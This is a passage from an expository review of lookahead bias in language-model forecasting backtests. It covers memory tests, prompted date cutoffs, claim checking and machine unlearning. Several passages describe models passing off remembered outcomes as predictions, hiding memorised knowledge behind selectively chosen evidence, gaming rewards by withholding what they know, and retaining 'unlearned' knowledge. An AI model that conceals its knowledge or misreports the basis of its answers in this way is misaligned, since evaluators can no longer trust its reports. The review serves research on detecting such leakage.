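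They first tested memory directly. They gave each model only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter had been above or below 2 per cent. They scored the answers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter of high growth than for a randomly chosen quarter of low growth. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect recall gives 1.

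When each question was put to the ChronoGPT model with a training cutoff in the previous year, the AUC was 0.48. But the single model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 over all 100 quarters, although its training data could not have included the figures for most of them. A model can do this if its answers vary with the date in a way that happens to match the economy. For example, a model that tends to answer "above" for years far from 2008 would do better than chance if growth was usually strong in those years.

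The 2011 model's score of 0.64 includes 47 quarters that its training data could have covered. On the other 53, it scored 0.59. But other point-in-time models did even better on quarters after their cutoffs. Arunkumar and colleagues, who included two models from the DatedGPT series, split each model's results at its cutoff. This is the usual check with an unusually reliable cutoff date.

| Model and cutoff | AUC, outcomes before cutoff | AUC, outcomes after cutoff | Difference |
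|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, 2011 | 0.71 (47 quarters) | 0.59 (53) | 0.12 |
| ChronoGPT, 2015 | 0.60 (63) | 0.66 (37) | −0.06 |
| ChronoGPT, 2019 | 0.51 (79) | 0.70 (21) | −0.19 |
| DatedGPT, 2016 | 0.54 (67) | 0.66 (33) | −0.12 |
| DatedGPT, 2020 | 0.39 (83) | 0.33 (17) | 0.06 |

If the models remembered outcomes, they should score higher on quarters before their cutoff than on quarters after it, but three of the five scored lower. None of the differences is significant. The quarters before and after a cutoff also come from different economic periods, so Arunkumar and colleagues compared models on the same questions. They used the quarters between two successive cutoffs to test whether the later model, which could have seen the outcomes, did better than the earlier one. It did in two of five comparisons. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 quarters, and the narrowest uncertainty interval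 was 0.61 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests do not show whether the small models remember anything about economic growth.

The ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven did significantly better than the year-by-year ChronoGPT series after a correction for seven comparisons. They seem to have memorized which years had strong growth, but there was no clear evidence that they could distinguish the quarters within a year. The ordinary models also differ from ChronoGPT in size and amount of training text. They scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than the ChronoGPT model with a 2024 cutoff, which could have seen nearly all the outcomes, but none of these differences was significant after the same correction.

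Without a reference, a high score on a memory test can be mistaken for recall, as a second test shows. Arunkumar and colleagues gave the models dates on which the Federal Reserve had changed its interest-rate target and asked whether each change was an increase or a cut. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.95, but the year-by-year DatedGPT series, which could not have known the answers, scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't identify what the DatedGPT models were relying on and drew no conclusion from the test.

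### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Another way to look for leakage is membership inference, which tests whether particular documents were in the training data. A common measure, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the 20% of a document's tokens that the model rated least likely. A model should assign higher probabilities to the rare words in a text it was trained on, so a higher average suggests that the text was in its training data.

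A model may also find a text predictable for reasons other than having seen it. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, which found that such methods barely beat chance on the models it tested. Earlier studies had reported success because the texts the model had seen came from a different period from those it hadn't. A backtest always has this problem because the cutoff divides the texts by date.

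Comparing scores from before and after the cutoff can mislead badly. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the ChronoGPT models on Federal Reserve documents from before each model's cutoff, which the model might have seen, and on documents from after it, which the model could not have seen. On a simple average of log-probabilities, the AUC was between 0.16 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The later documents therefore usually looked more familiar than the earlier ones, probably because the Federal Reserve's language changed over the decades.

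They could look for the documents in OLMo-2's main pretraining data, which are public and searchable. They took up to three 14-word passages from each document, choosing ones that had not appeared in an earlier Federal Reserve text, and searched for exact copies. They found at least one passage from 68 per cent of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 onwards. The latest document with a match was the statement of 2 November 2022, although the developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. The search could have missed documents that were in the data in a slightly different form, and some matches may come only from news articles that quoted the passage. The search also left out data from the later stages of training.

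When Arunkumar and colleagues compared only documents of the same type from the same year, Min-K% Prob was not significantly better than chance at separating those the search had found in OLMo-2's data from those it had not (AUC 0.54). Its AUC across all documents was 0.77, but differences between document types could have raised that figure. The search had found nearly all the statements up to 2022 but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes, and Min-K% Prob separates statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83.

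This weakens tests of lookahead bias that rely on similar measures. Gao, Jiang and Yan, for example, found that a model predicted share returns better when a headline seemed more familiar to it. Headlines from some periods, or about some kinds of company, may be both easier to predict as text and easier to trade on. They found no significant link after the cutoff, which supports their reading, but there is usually much less data from that period, so a link would be harder to detect.

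### Looking for memory in forecast accuracy

A model that remembers outcomes might still not use them in a forecast. To test whether it does, Arunkumar and colleagues built a system that estimates US economic growth for the current quarter before the official figure comes out. The system combined eleven monthly indicators, as they stood at the time, with a language model's ratings of the latest Federal Reserve document, such as its level of concern about inflation. They ran it at 150 monthly dates covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, excluding the two quarters the pandemic disrupted most.

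They then calculated the lookahead premium, which is how much better a model whose training covers the test period scores than one whose training doesn't. Here it is the percentage by which the forecast error fell when they replaced the year-by-year ChronoGPT series with a model that could have seen the outcomes. For growth, the premiums of eight such models ranged from −0.9 to 3.4 per cent. The smallest premium they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting ranged from 8.8 to 13.1 per cent.

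The results also depended heavily on single years. Without 2021, all eight premiums were negative, and without 2020 they ran from zero to 7.7 per cent. The premium for the ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff also fell, from 0.6 per cent to −4.1 per cent without 2021, although all the outcomes came after its cutoff. The swing therefore probably came from poor forecasts by the year-by-year series in 2021. A more basic problem was that the system without any text predicted growth no better than the average of past growth figures. Inflation was a fairer test, because the system's error was less than half that of the past average. But the premiums for inflation were no higher than 0.9 per cent, and two of the models did worse than the year-by-year series.

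More data would help, but economic data arrive slowly. If precision improves with the square root of the number of quarters, detecting a premium of 3.4 per cent would take roughly 7 to 15 times as many quarters as this study had, or 80 to 190 years of data. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring memory directly instead, by asking a model about past outcomes and comparing its answers with those of models that can't know the outcomes.

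## Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a date

A prompted cutoff is an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing from after a given date. If it worked, nobody would need to train a model for each year. A tester could tell the best available model that the year is 2007 or 2019 and have decades of past events to test it on. This would require one extra sentence in the prompt and no access to the parameters, so it would also work on closed models. Sarkar and Vafa's Covid test gave a reason to doubt the method, since some forecasts from 2019 still mentioned Covid under a similar instruction.

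### Questions that don't mention the later event

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao et al.) tested prompted cutoffs on three sets of questions. The first set covered facts that had changed, such as who the US president was. The second covered the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not a video app. In the third set, a later event affected the answer but was not mentioned in the question. For example, anyone asked in 2018 when the Tokyo Olympics would take place would have said 2020, so a model that answers 2021 must be using information about the pandemic.

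DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o averaged success rates of about 82.5 per cent on the factual questions and 70.0 per cent on the word meanings, but only 19.2 per cent on the questions like the Olympics one. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on those questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 per cent, depending on the wording of the instruction.

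The higher rates for reasoning models are weak evidence that they can ignore later events, because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the instruction made the model switch from one of two answers to the other. A model can switch by reasoning that the pandemic came after 2018 and should therefore be left out, which requires remembering the pandemic. This method works for the Olympics because everyone in 2018 expected the same date. If the question is whether a recession will begin within a year, there is no agreed 2018 answer to reconstruct, and the model has to estimate a probability while knowing what happened.

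Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, raised the success rate by having the model write two short sentences before its answer, one restating its cutoff and the other recalling relevant facts from before it, with their years. The table shows how often models then picked the answer that was right at the time, on questions like the Olympics one.

| Model | Instruction alone | With "think step by step" | With cutoff restated and dated facts recalled |
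|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate, possibly because writing out related facts brings up later ones. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same instruction, GPT-4o switched its answer on 14.4 per cent of these questions in Gao and colleagues' test and 56.7 per cent in Asai and colleagues' test. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

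They also built a test from 900 wars, battles and other events since 1201. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with cutoffs from the year of the event to nine years before it. The two extra sentences raised average success from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent, though the model still failed about one time in ten. The right answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would also have raised the score.

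### What models write under a cutoff

Choosing between two answers is an artificial task. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for information from after the stated cutoff in answers that models wrote themselves. In one task, they asked for the dates of unexpected events, such as the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. Nobody could have known such a date in advance, so the only valid response was to decline. They counted a correct date as a leak, but only for events whose dates the model also gave correctly when asked without a cutoff.

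GPT-4o leaked later information 67.3 per cent of the time when the date was set to a week before the event. Adding an explicit warning not to use later information reduced this to 38.0 per cent. With the date set a year before the event, the rates were 12.1 per cent without the warning and 3.5 per cent with it. Backtests often ask about the next few weeks, where the instruction worked worst. The warning did not help Gemini 1.5 Pro at one week (97.4 per cent without it and 97.7 per cent with it), but asking the model to check its answer and try again reduced the rate to 20.0 per cent.

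The warning did not reduce leakage on some open-ended tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked for notable research papers published before a cutoff, GPT-4o's leakage rate was 82 per cent without the warning and 86 per cent with it.

In another task, models predicted the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and a prediction within 3 per cent of the true price counted as a leak. The warning cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 86.6 to 7.2 per cent. But the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491, so although GPT-4o had mostly stopped giving the remembered price, its forecasts were not close to those of an informed person at the time.

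Newer models still leak information from after the cutoff they are given. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused the questions about unexpected events and set the cutoff one day before each event. GPT-5.4 gave the date 49.6 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 48.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.0 per cent. When the cutoff was 30 days before the event, GPT-5.4 fell to 7.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.2 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 40.5 per cent.

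Ding and colleagues also found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that placing the instruction before the question worked better than placing it after. Two testers running the same backtest with the same cutoff date could therefore get different scores just from how they phrased the instruction.

### Forecasts under a prompted cutoff

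A model can avoid stating any later fact and still forecast better because of what it knows, so in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues measured forecasts. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these, 201 resolved before all the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the outcomes, and 276 resolved after all of them. Li and colleagues argued that if the models really ignored what they had learned, they should score about equally well on both groups.

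Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction narrowed that gap by 48 per cent overall. It narrowed the gap by 91 per cent on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive much more coverage.

A tester reading the models' reasoning would have missed most of this. When Li and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98 per cent of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. GPT-4o checked for these references and agreed with human checkers on 94 per cent of a sample of 36. The models trained to reason made such references slightly less often than the others, but had a larger remaining gap in Brier score, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

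Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 per cent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited votes held that year in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Other answers are impossible to judge, because a careful forecaster could have written the same thing without knowing the outcome. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024 a 4 per cent chance, on the grounds that ceasefires within a year are rare.

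However, some of the remaining 52 per cent comes from the difficulty of forecasting further ahead, not from memory of outcomes. The instruction set the same date for both groups, so the later questions were further in the future. Someone in January 2023 could predict events that autumn better than events in 2025, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would show a gap for the same reason.

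Li and colleagues point out that people on Metaculus did about equally well on the two groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But they were reading current news when they answered, whereas the models' knowledge was more out of date for the later questions. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

To control for difficulty, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024, so it should not have seen the outcomes. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they give a cutoff of January 2025 in this comparison but December 2024 elsewhere. DeepSeek has not published a date. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek's better score on the 2024 questions was not because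 it is a better forecaster in general.

This rules out the explanation that the questions were harder for everyone. But text up to the new year also covers October's polls and November's negotiations, and training on it would improve a model's forecasts for December even if it contained none of the outcomes. Using that information still breaks an instruction to ignore everything since 2023, but it is not the same as recalling the outcome. The difference of 0.068 combines the two effects.

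Li and colleagues' quarterly scores are better evidence that the models remembered outcomes. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its own cutoff, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its later one. Recency should not cause sudden drops at different dates for different models. However, quarterly averages are coarse and can make a steep decline look like a sudden drop. The results show convincingly that later knowledge still helps models that are told to ignore it, but they don't show how much of that help comes from remembered outcomes.

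### Known answers presented as predictions

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests separately what a model gets right and what it claims to know. The researchers gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions that asked it to predict figures such as US inflation in June 2023. Each option combined a value with a claim that the model either already knew the outcome or was making a prediction. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to assume that it was the last day of the month before the one in question.

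The instruction cut the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but its accuracy barely changed. That accuracy is hard to explain as sensible guessing, because the figure excludes months in which repeating the previous value would have been correct. GPT-5 was still choosing the values it remembered, but now it labelled them as predictions. A stricter instruction might have lowered accuracy too, since the researchers used the "assume that today is" wording, which Ding and colleagues found to be the weaker kind.

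A tester also cannot solve the problem by asking the model which outcomes it knows and discarding those questions. Without any date instruction, GPT-5 gave the right value for 61 per cent of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27 per cent expected from guessing.

Hidden knowledge is even harder to spot when the model answers with a probability. Suppose the evidence available at the time supports a probability of 0.4, the event happens, and the model answers 0.6. It may justify this answer using only true facts from before the as-of date, by selecting the ones that pointed toward the event or giving them more weight. Its squared error is then 0.16 instead of 0.36, and a reader could check every sentence without finding a leak. A worse score would not prove that the model doesn't know the outcome, because a model that knows it can hedge on purpose. Stronger methods of enforcing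 a cutoff mostly act on the same written statements, so they have the same limit.

### Training a model to respect the date

Ding and colleagues trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, to recognise leaks. They first had GPT-5.4 critique candidate answers, given the question and a cutoff. Each critique explained which statements relied on later information and whether the answer was acceptable. They then trained the Qwen models to write the same critiques. In the test, the Qwen models answered questions without writing a critique first.

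They report leakage fell by 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger. Each figure is the average of a very large fall on the questions about unexpected events and a much smaller fall on a task of writing facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a given date.

| Model | Event dates, before training | Event dates, after | Wikipedia topics, before | Wikipedia topics, after |
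|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.75% | 0.75% | 21.82% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.80% | 5.80% | 23.34% | 11.76% |

The fall on event dates is easy to overrate because every question concerned an event after the cutoff, and the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer. A model that had learned to give that answer to every question would have scored zero, the best possible score.

The Wikipedia task is a better test because the model still has to write something true. The smaller model's share of statements supported by information from before the cutoff rose from 61.7 to 66.2 per cent, so it did not avoid leaks just by becoming vague. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques about dates with critiques about factual accuracy alone, leakage on this task was 22.0 per cent, no better than before training, so the critiques about dates evidently taught the models something about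 dates. But neither task asks for a probability, so the results don't show whether the models' forecasts relied any less on information from after the cutoff.

*TEMPO* trains a model on predictions, including share returns, athletes' salaries and court decisions. The model writes several answers to each question and lists the dated evidence for each. If any answer in the group cites evidence from after the as-of date, the reward for each answer depends only on how many such items it cites. An answer with $n$ late items earns $e^{-0.5n}$, which is 1 for none and 0.61 for one. The training rewards accuracy only when no answer in the group cites late evidence. This reduced leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent, and performance improved by 6–13 per cent on tasks where the older evidence was informative.

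That improvement may mean that the model learned to make better use of old evidence, or that it learned to use outcomes from its pretraining data without mentioning them. The accuracy reward depends on the true outcome, so an answer that relied on a memorized outcome but listed only older evidence would earn a high reward. A similar improvement on events from after the model's cutoff would support the first explanation.

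### Checking a forecast claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, leave the model unchanged and check the claims behind its forecasts. In their system, TimeSPEC, the model runs a date-restricted search and writes a forecast with supporting claims. A checker looks up when each claim first became public. If any claim became public after the search's date limit, the model searches again and writes a new version. The model then makes its final forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

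They also measure how much the late claims matter. They rerun the forecast with different subsets of the claims and calculate each claim's Shapley value, $\phi_i$, which is its average effect on the forecast over every order in which the claims could be added. With $\ell_i = 1$ for a late claim and 0 for any other, the leakage is

$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

Qwen3.5-35B was asked to forecast, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. It made seven claims in support of its forecast. Four were about a settlement Musk reached at the end of September, although the model dated some of these claims to late August. By this measure, 46 per cent of the forecast's support was leaked.

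The table gives results for 1,942 questions that resolved before all three models' cutoffs. Each cell shows measured leakage and then the Brier score.

| Model | Date instruction only | Date-restricted search, no checks | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2%, 0.195 | 13.1%, 0.146 | 1.8%, 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 1.0%, 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0%, 0.161 | 4.7%, 0.158 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

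TimeSPEC removed most of the later information that the search had returned, which makes it useful for cleaning up search results. The Brier scores became only slightly worse, either because that information had contributed little or because the models were still using what they remembered.

The leakage measure cannot settle which, because Shapley values only divide up the difference between the forecast with all the claims and the forecast with none. A model given no claims still has everything it learned in training. Suppose it would answer 0.9 from memory alone, and one properly dated claim raises this to 0.95. The measured leakage is then zero, because the whole 0.05 increase is attributed to that claim.

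One of Zhang and colleagues' cases may be an example. They asked Qwen3.5-35B to predict, as of 1 December 2019, how five healthcare companies would rank by share return over the next six months. With only a date instruction, the model ranked them perfectly, and its reasons mentioned Covid and Moderna's vaccine. With TimeSPEC, measured leakage fell to zero and all the reasons came from 2019 or earlier. The model still put Moderna first, and its ranking scored 0.85, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0.5. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fair inference from Moderna's strong 2019. It could be, but the model that made the final ranking could see Moderna's name and had been trained on news of the vaccine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks later knowledge without removing it.

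Checking can also make a forecast worse than one that simply uses the information available at the time. TimeSPEC predicted that the basketball player Kevin Durant would sign for $29.5 million a year in 2019, but he signed for about $41 million. The league maximum for a player of his experience was already known to be roughly $39.9 million, so a well-informed forecaster could have come much closer.

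### Hiding names and dates

A tester can also remove the details that the model could use to recall later events, instead of telling it what to ignore. A headline about Apple becomes a headline about "Company A", with no date. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Glasserman and Lin used anonymised headlines to separate the effect of hindsight from that of a model's general knowledge about a company. The two are hard to separate because hiding the name removes both. An analyst in 2015 knew what Apple sold and who its competitors were, but a model given only "Company A" cannot use that legitimate knowledge.

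The rest of the text may also reveal what the tester has hidden. GPT-4o, for example, could usually date the undated front-page headlines that Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed it. A model can just as easily recognise an unnamed company if the story describes a well-known product or takeover. The tester can keep removing details until the model no longer identifies the company or the date, but a forecaster may need those details. A model that fails to name the company when asked may still associate the story with what happened next.

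## Removing later knowledge from a trained model

Claim checks, hidden names and instructions about dates leave a model's parameters unchanged. Machine unlearning is an attempt to change them so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers first pursued it for privacy, because a person can ask a company to delete their records after it has trained a model on them. If it worked for dates, a tester could take the best open model, remove its knowledge of everything after 2015, and run backtests from 2016 onwards without paying to train a new model.

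### The model that retraining would have produced

Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to delete (the forget set) and $A$ the training procedure. The existing model is $A(D)$. The target of unlearning is

$$A(D \setminus F),$$

the model that the same procedure would have produced from the remaining data (the retain set).

Exact unlearning produces this model, and the simplest way to do it is to retrain from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", though it is usually too expensive for today's largest models. Sharded training makes exact unlearning cheaper. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it.

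A random division would put text from after 2015 in every part, so a 2015 cutoff would mean retraining all of them. The developer could avoid this by dividing the data by date and dropping the models for later years. Some newer designs work this way, with parts that a tester can switch off by year. But the developer has to plan for deletion before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to such a scheme.

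The target model, which is retrained without the deleted period, can still predict that period well. Ye (2026) showed this in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* with small forecasting models that rank about 480 American companies by how much their share prices will fluctuate over the next five days. These models take 3 to 18 minutes to retrain, so Ye could compare 3,200 pairs of models trained with and without a given period. In one case, a model trained on data that included 2020 made predictions for that year that had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the actual outcomes. The model retrained without 2020 scored 0.51, so most of the first model's skill on 2020 came from patterns in other years. When Ye used an unlearning method that pushes predictions for the deleted year towards random noise, the correlation on a later test year fell from 0.49 to as low as 0.42.

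Ye also found that "delete 2020" can mean several things. A share's return on one day in March 2020 is part of the outcome that the model is trained to predict in some examples. It is also part of the 64-day price history in later examples, and may have influenced the choice of model settings. Deleting the examples whose price histories include 2020, as well as those whose outcomes do, removes about 25 per cent more data. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) likewise warns against deleting only the examples with outcomes in the unwanted period. Language models raise similar questions, such as what to do with a 2014 web page that has reader comments from 2019.

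### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead of retraining it. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters $\theta$ in small steps that make the training text more probable, which lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta),$$

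where $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set and $\eta$ is the step size. The loss has no upper limit, so the steps can continue until they damage the model's other abilities. A common variant, gradient difference, also lowers the loss on a sample of the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. For a passage in the forget set, let $r$ be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one. NPO minimises

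$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. Compared with gradient ascent, the push on the passage is multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is down to 2 per cent once the passage has become $10^{20}$ times less likely. That sounds extreme, but in a passage of 500 tokens it takes only a 9 per cent fall in the probability of each token.

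In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared eight approximate unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. They used each method to remove either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then compared the result with a model retrained without that text. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But they often damaged general performance, and they worked poorly when there was more text to remove or when removal requests were repeated. Only one method avoided serious privacy leakage. The others left evidence of whether the deleted text had been in the training data.

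One such sign is over-unlearning, where the deleted text becomes less probable than it would be to a model that had never seen it. This would distort a backtest too. After gradient ascent on articles reporting that a candidate won, the model may give that candidate a lower chance than an uninformed model would. If the uninformed forecast was 0.4 and the model gives 0.28, its squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The outcome still influences the forecast, but now it makes the model look worse than it is.

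### Why a date is harder to remove than a book

The news forget set in MUSE has 0.8 million tokens. If a model were trained on 10 trillion tokens and a tenth of them came from after the cutoff date, the forget set would have a trillion tokens, over a million times as many. The approximate methods already performed poorly on the larger forget sets in MUSE.

Passing MUSE also requires less forgetting than a date cutoff does. Its forget and retain sets are random selections of BBC articles from the same period, after August 2023, so a model can pass while still knowing a great deal about that period from the articles it was supposed to keep.

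A tester can't make the request smaller by listing the facts to delete. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) found that a model can often infer a deleted fact from related facts it still has. For example, a model that no longer states that there was a pandemic in 2020 might infer it from the postponed Olympics, the rise of remote work and Moderna's share price. The paper proposes mapping the related facts and deleting enough of them that the model can no longer infer the target fact. This may be manageable for a single fact, but the facts that support everything after 2015 are spread across all the later text.

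Besides teaching a model facts, later text changes how the model interprets words, which events it treats as important, and which companies it tends to mention. Bogen and colleagues argue that developers can remove identifiable documents before training, but cannot isolate and delete a general pattern in a trained model.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) distinguishes the year a model gives when asked from the year its associations imply. The researchers edited the parameters of a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, to change the implied year. The edit brought the implied year to within six years of the target for all eight target years they tried, but it did not update the year the model gave when asked.

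A year-by-year backtest would also need a different deletion for each cutoff. Ding and colleagues point out that whether an answer is acceptable depends on the date as well as its content. A fact from 2017 has to be missing from the model with a 2016 cutoff but present in the one with a 2018 cutoff.

### Removal and suppression

A model may still contain a fact that no longer appears in its outputs. Bogen and colleagues therefore distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. They class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. The later survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes gradient-based methods similarly and calls true forgetting in large language models an open problem.

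Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a precise definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning should look no different, apart from random variation in training. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. For a forecasting question, it would have to allow for whatever the earlier text already revealed about the outcome.

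Deeb and Roger tested this on Llama 3 8B with several sets of facts, including the years of major events in the twentieth century. After unlearning, they retrained the model on some of the deleted facts and tested it on others, chosen so that learning the first group would not help in guessing the second. With all three methods they tried on facts from pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to at least 88 per cent of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. It should have stayed low if unlearning had removed the facts.

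The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Tests that teach a model new facts and then delete them may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones that matter for a backtest.

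Even if a model's outputs perfectly match those of a model that never learned the unwanted material, the knowledge may not be gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained some small models on both wanted and unwanted material, such as English and Korean text respectively, and others on the wanted material alone. They then adjusted the models trained on both until their outputs almost exactly matched those of the others. When both groups were trained further on the unwanted material, the adjusted models learned it much faster than the models that had never seen it.

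These results show that the hidden knowledge is still in the model and could be used, but they don't prove that it would affect forecasts in a backtest. A tester doesn't retrain the model during a backtest, and neither Deeb and Roger nor Lee, Foote and colleagues measured forecasts. The experiments with prompted cutoffs are a reason for concern, because models in those experiments used outcomes that they did not state.

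*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) comes closer to what a tester wants. The researchers trained models to stop disclosing a well-known algorithm, then checked whether the models could rediscover it with various levels of hints. But the training rewarded readable answers that did not reveal the algorithm, so a model could earn the reward by withholding what it knew. A later success could therefore be a reinvention or a memory that the hints brought back. A tester would have the same difficulty telling whether a good forecast was a prediction or a memory if the model had been trained to unlearn later events.

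Some methods make unlearned material harder to relearn. When Lee and colleagues trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model, the new network was much slower to relearn the unwanted material, in some cases almost as slow as one trained without it. A version that needs less compute adds noise to the unlearned model's parameters, then trains the noisy model to imitate the unlearned model as it was before the noise. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a retrained model while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, though less well than retraining.

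The imitation method's one real advantage for a date cutoff is that it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas retraining requires someone to date the whole corpus. But the new network learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it could learn any later knowledge that still affects them. A saving of 20 to 40 per cent would also still leave most of the cost of retraining for every cutoff year.

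### Subtracting later knowledge during generation

Most unlearning methods need access to the model's parameters. Others leave the parameters unchanged and alter the model's calculations or output while it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, notes that these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, designed one for financial backtests, called divergence decoding. It works on logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. They train two small models, $p$ on the material to forget and $q$ on material to keep. The difference between the two estimates how the unwanted material changes each token's score, and they apply it to the large model $P$:

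$$\text{adjusted logits} = l_P + \alpha\,(l_q - l_p).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a tester asks, as of the end of 2021, which company Microsoft will buy next. Microsoft announced its purchase of Activision Blizzard in January 2022. With invented logits for three possible answers and $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is:

| Next token | $l_P$ | $l_p$ | $l_q$ | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
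|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activision | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 42% |
| Discord | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11% | 42% |
| Pinterest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% | 16% |

The small models' logits differ only for Activision, so only its logit changes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ its probability would be 67 per cent, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it would be 21 per cent. To choose between these values of $\alpha$, the tester needs to know what a model without the later knowledge would have answered.

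Merchant and Levy had a retrained model for comparison when they tested the method on the MUSE news articles. They tried a range of settings and kept the one whose results came closest to the retrained model's. With that setting, divergence decoding matched or beat earlier methods at forgetting while preserving general performance. It also worked with very simple small models that predict each word from the previous two, although these were better at blocking exact quotations than at blocking knowledge. A tester working on a leading model would have no retrained version to guide the choice of setting.

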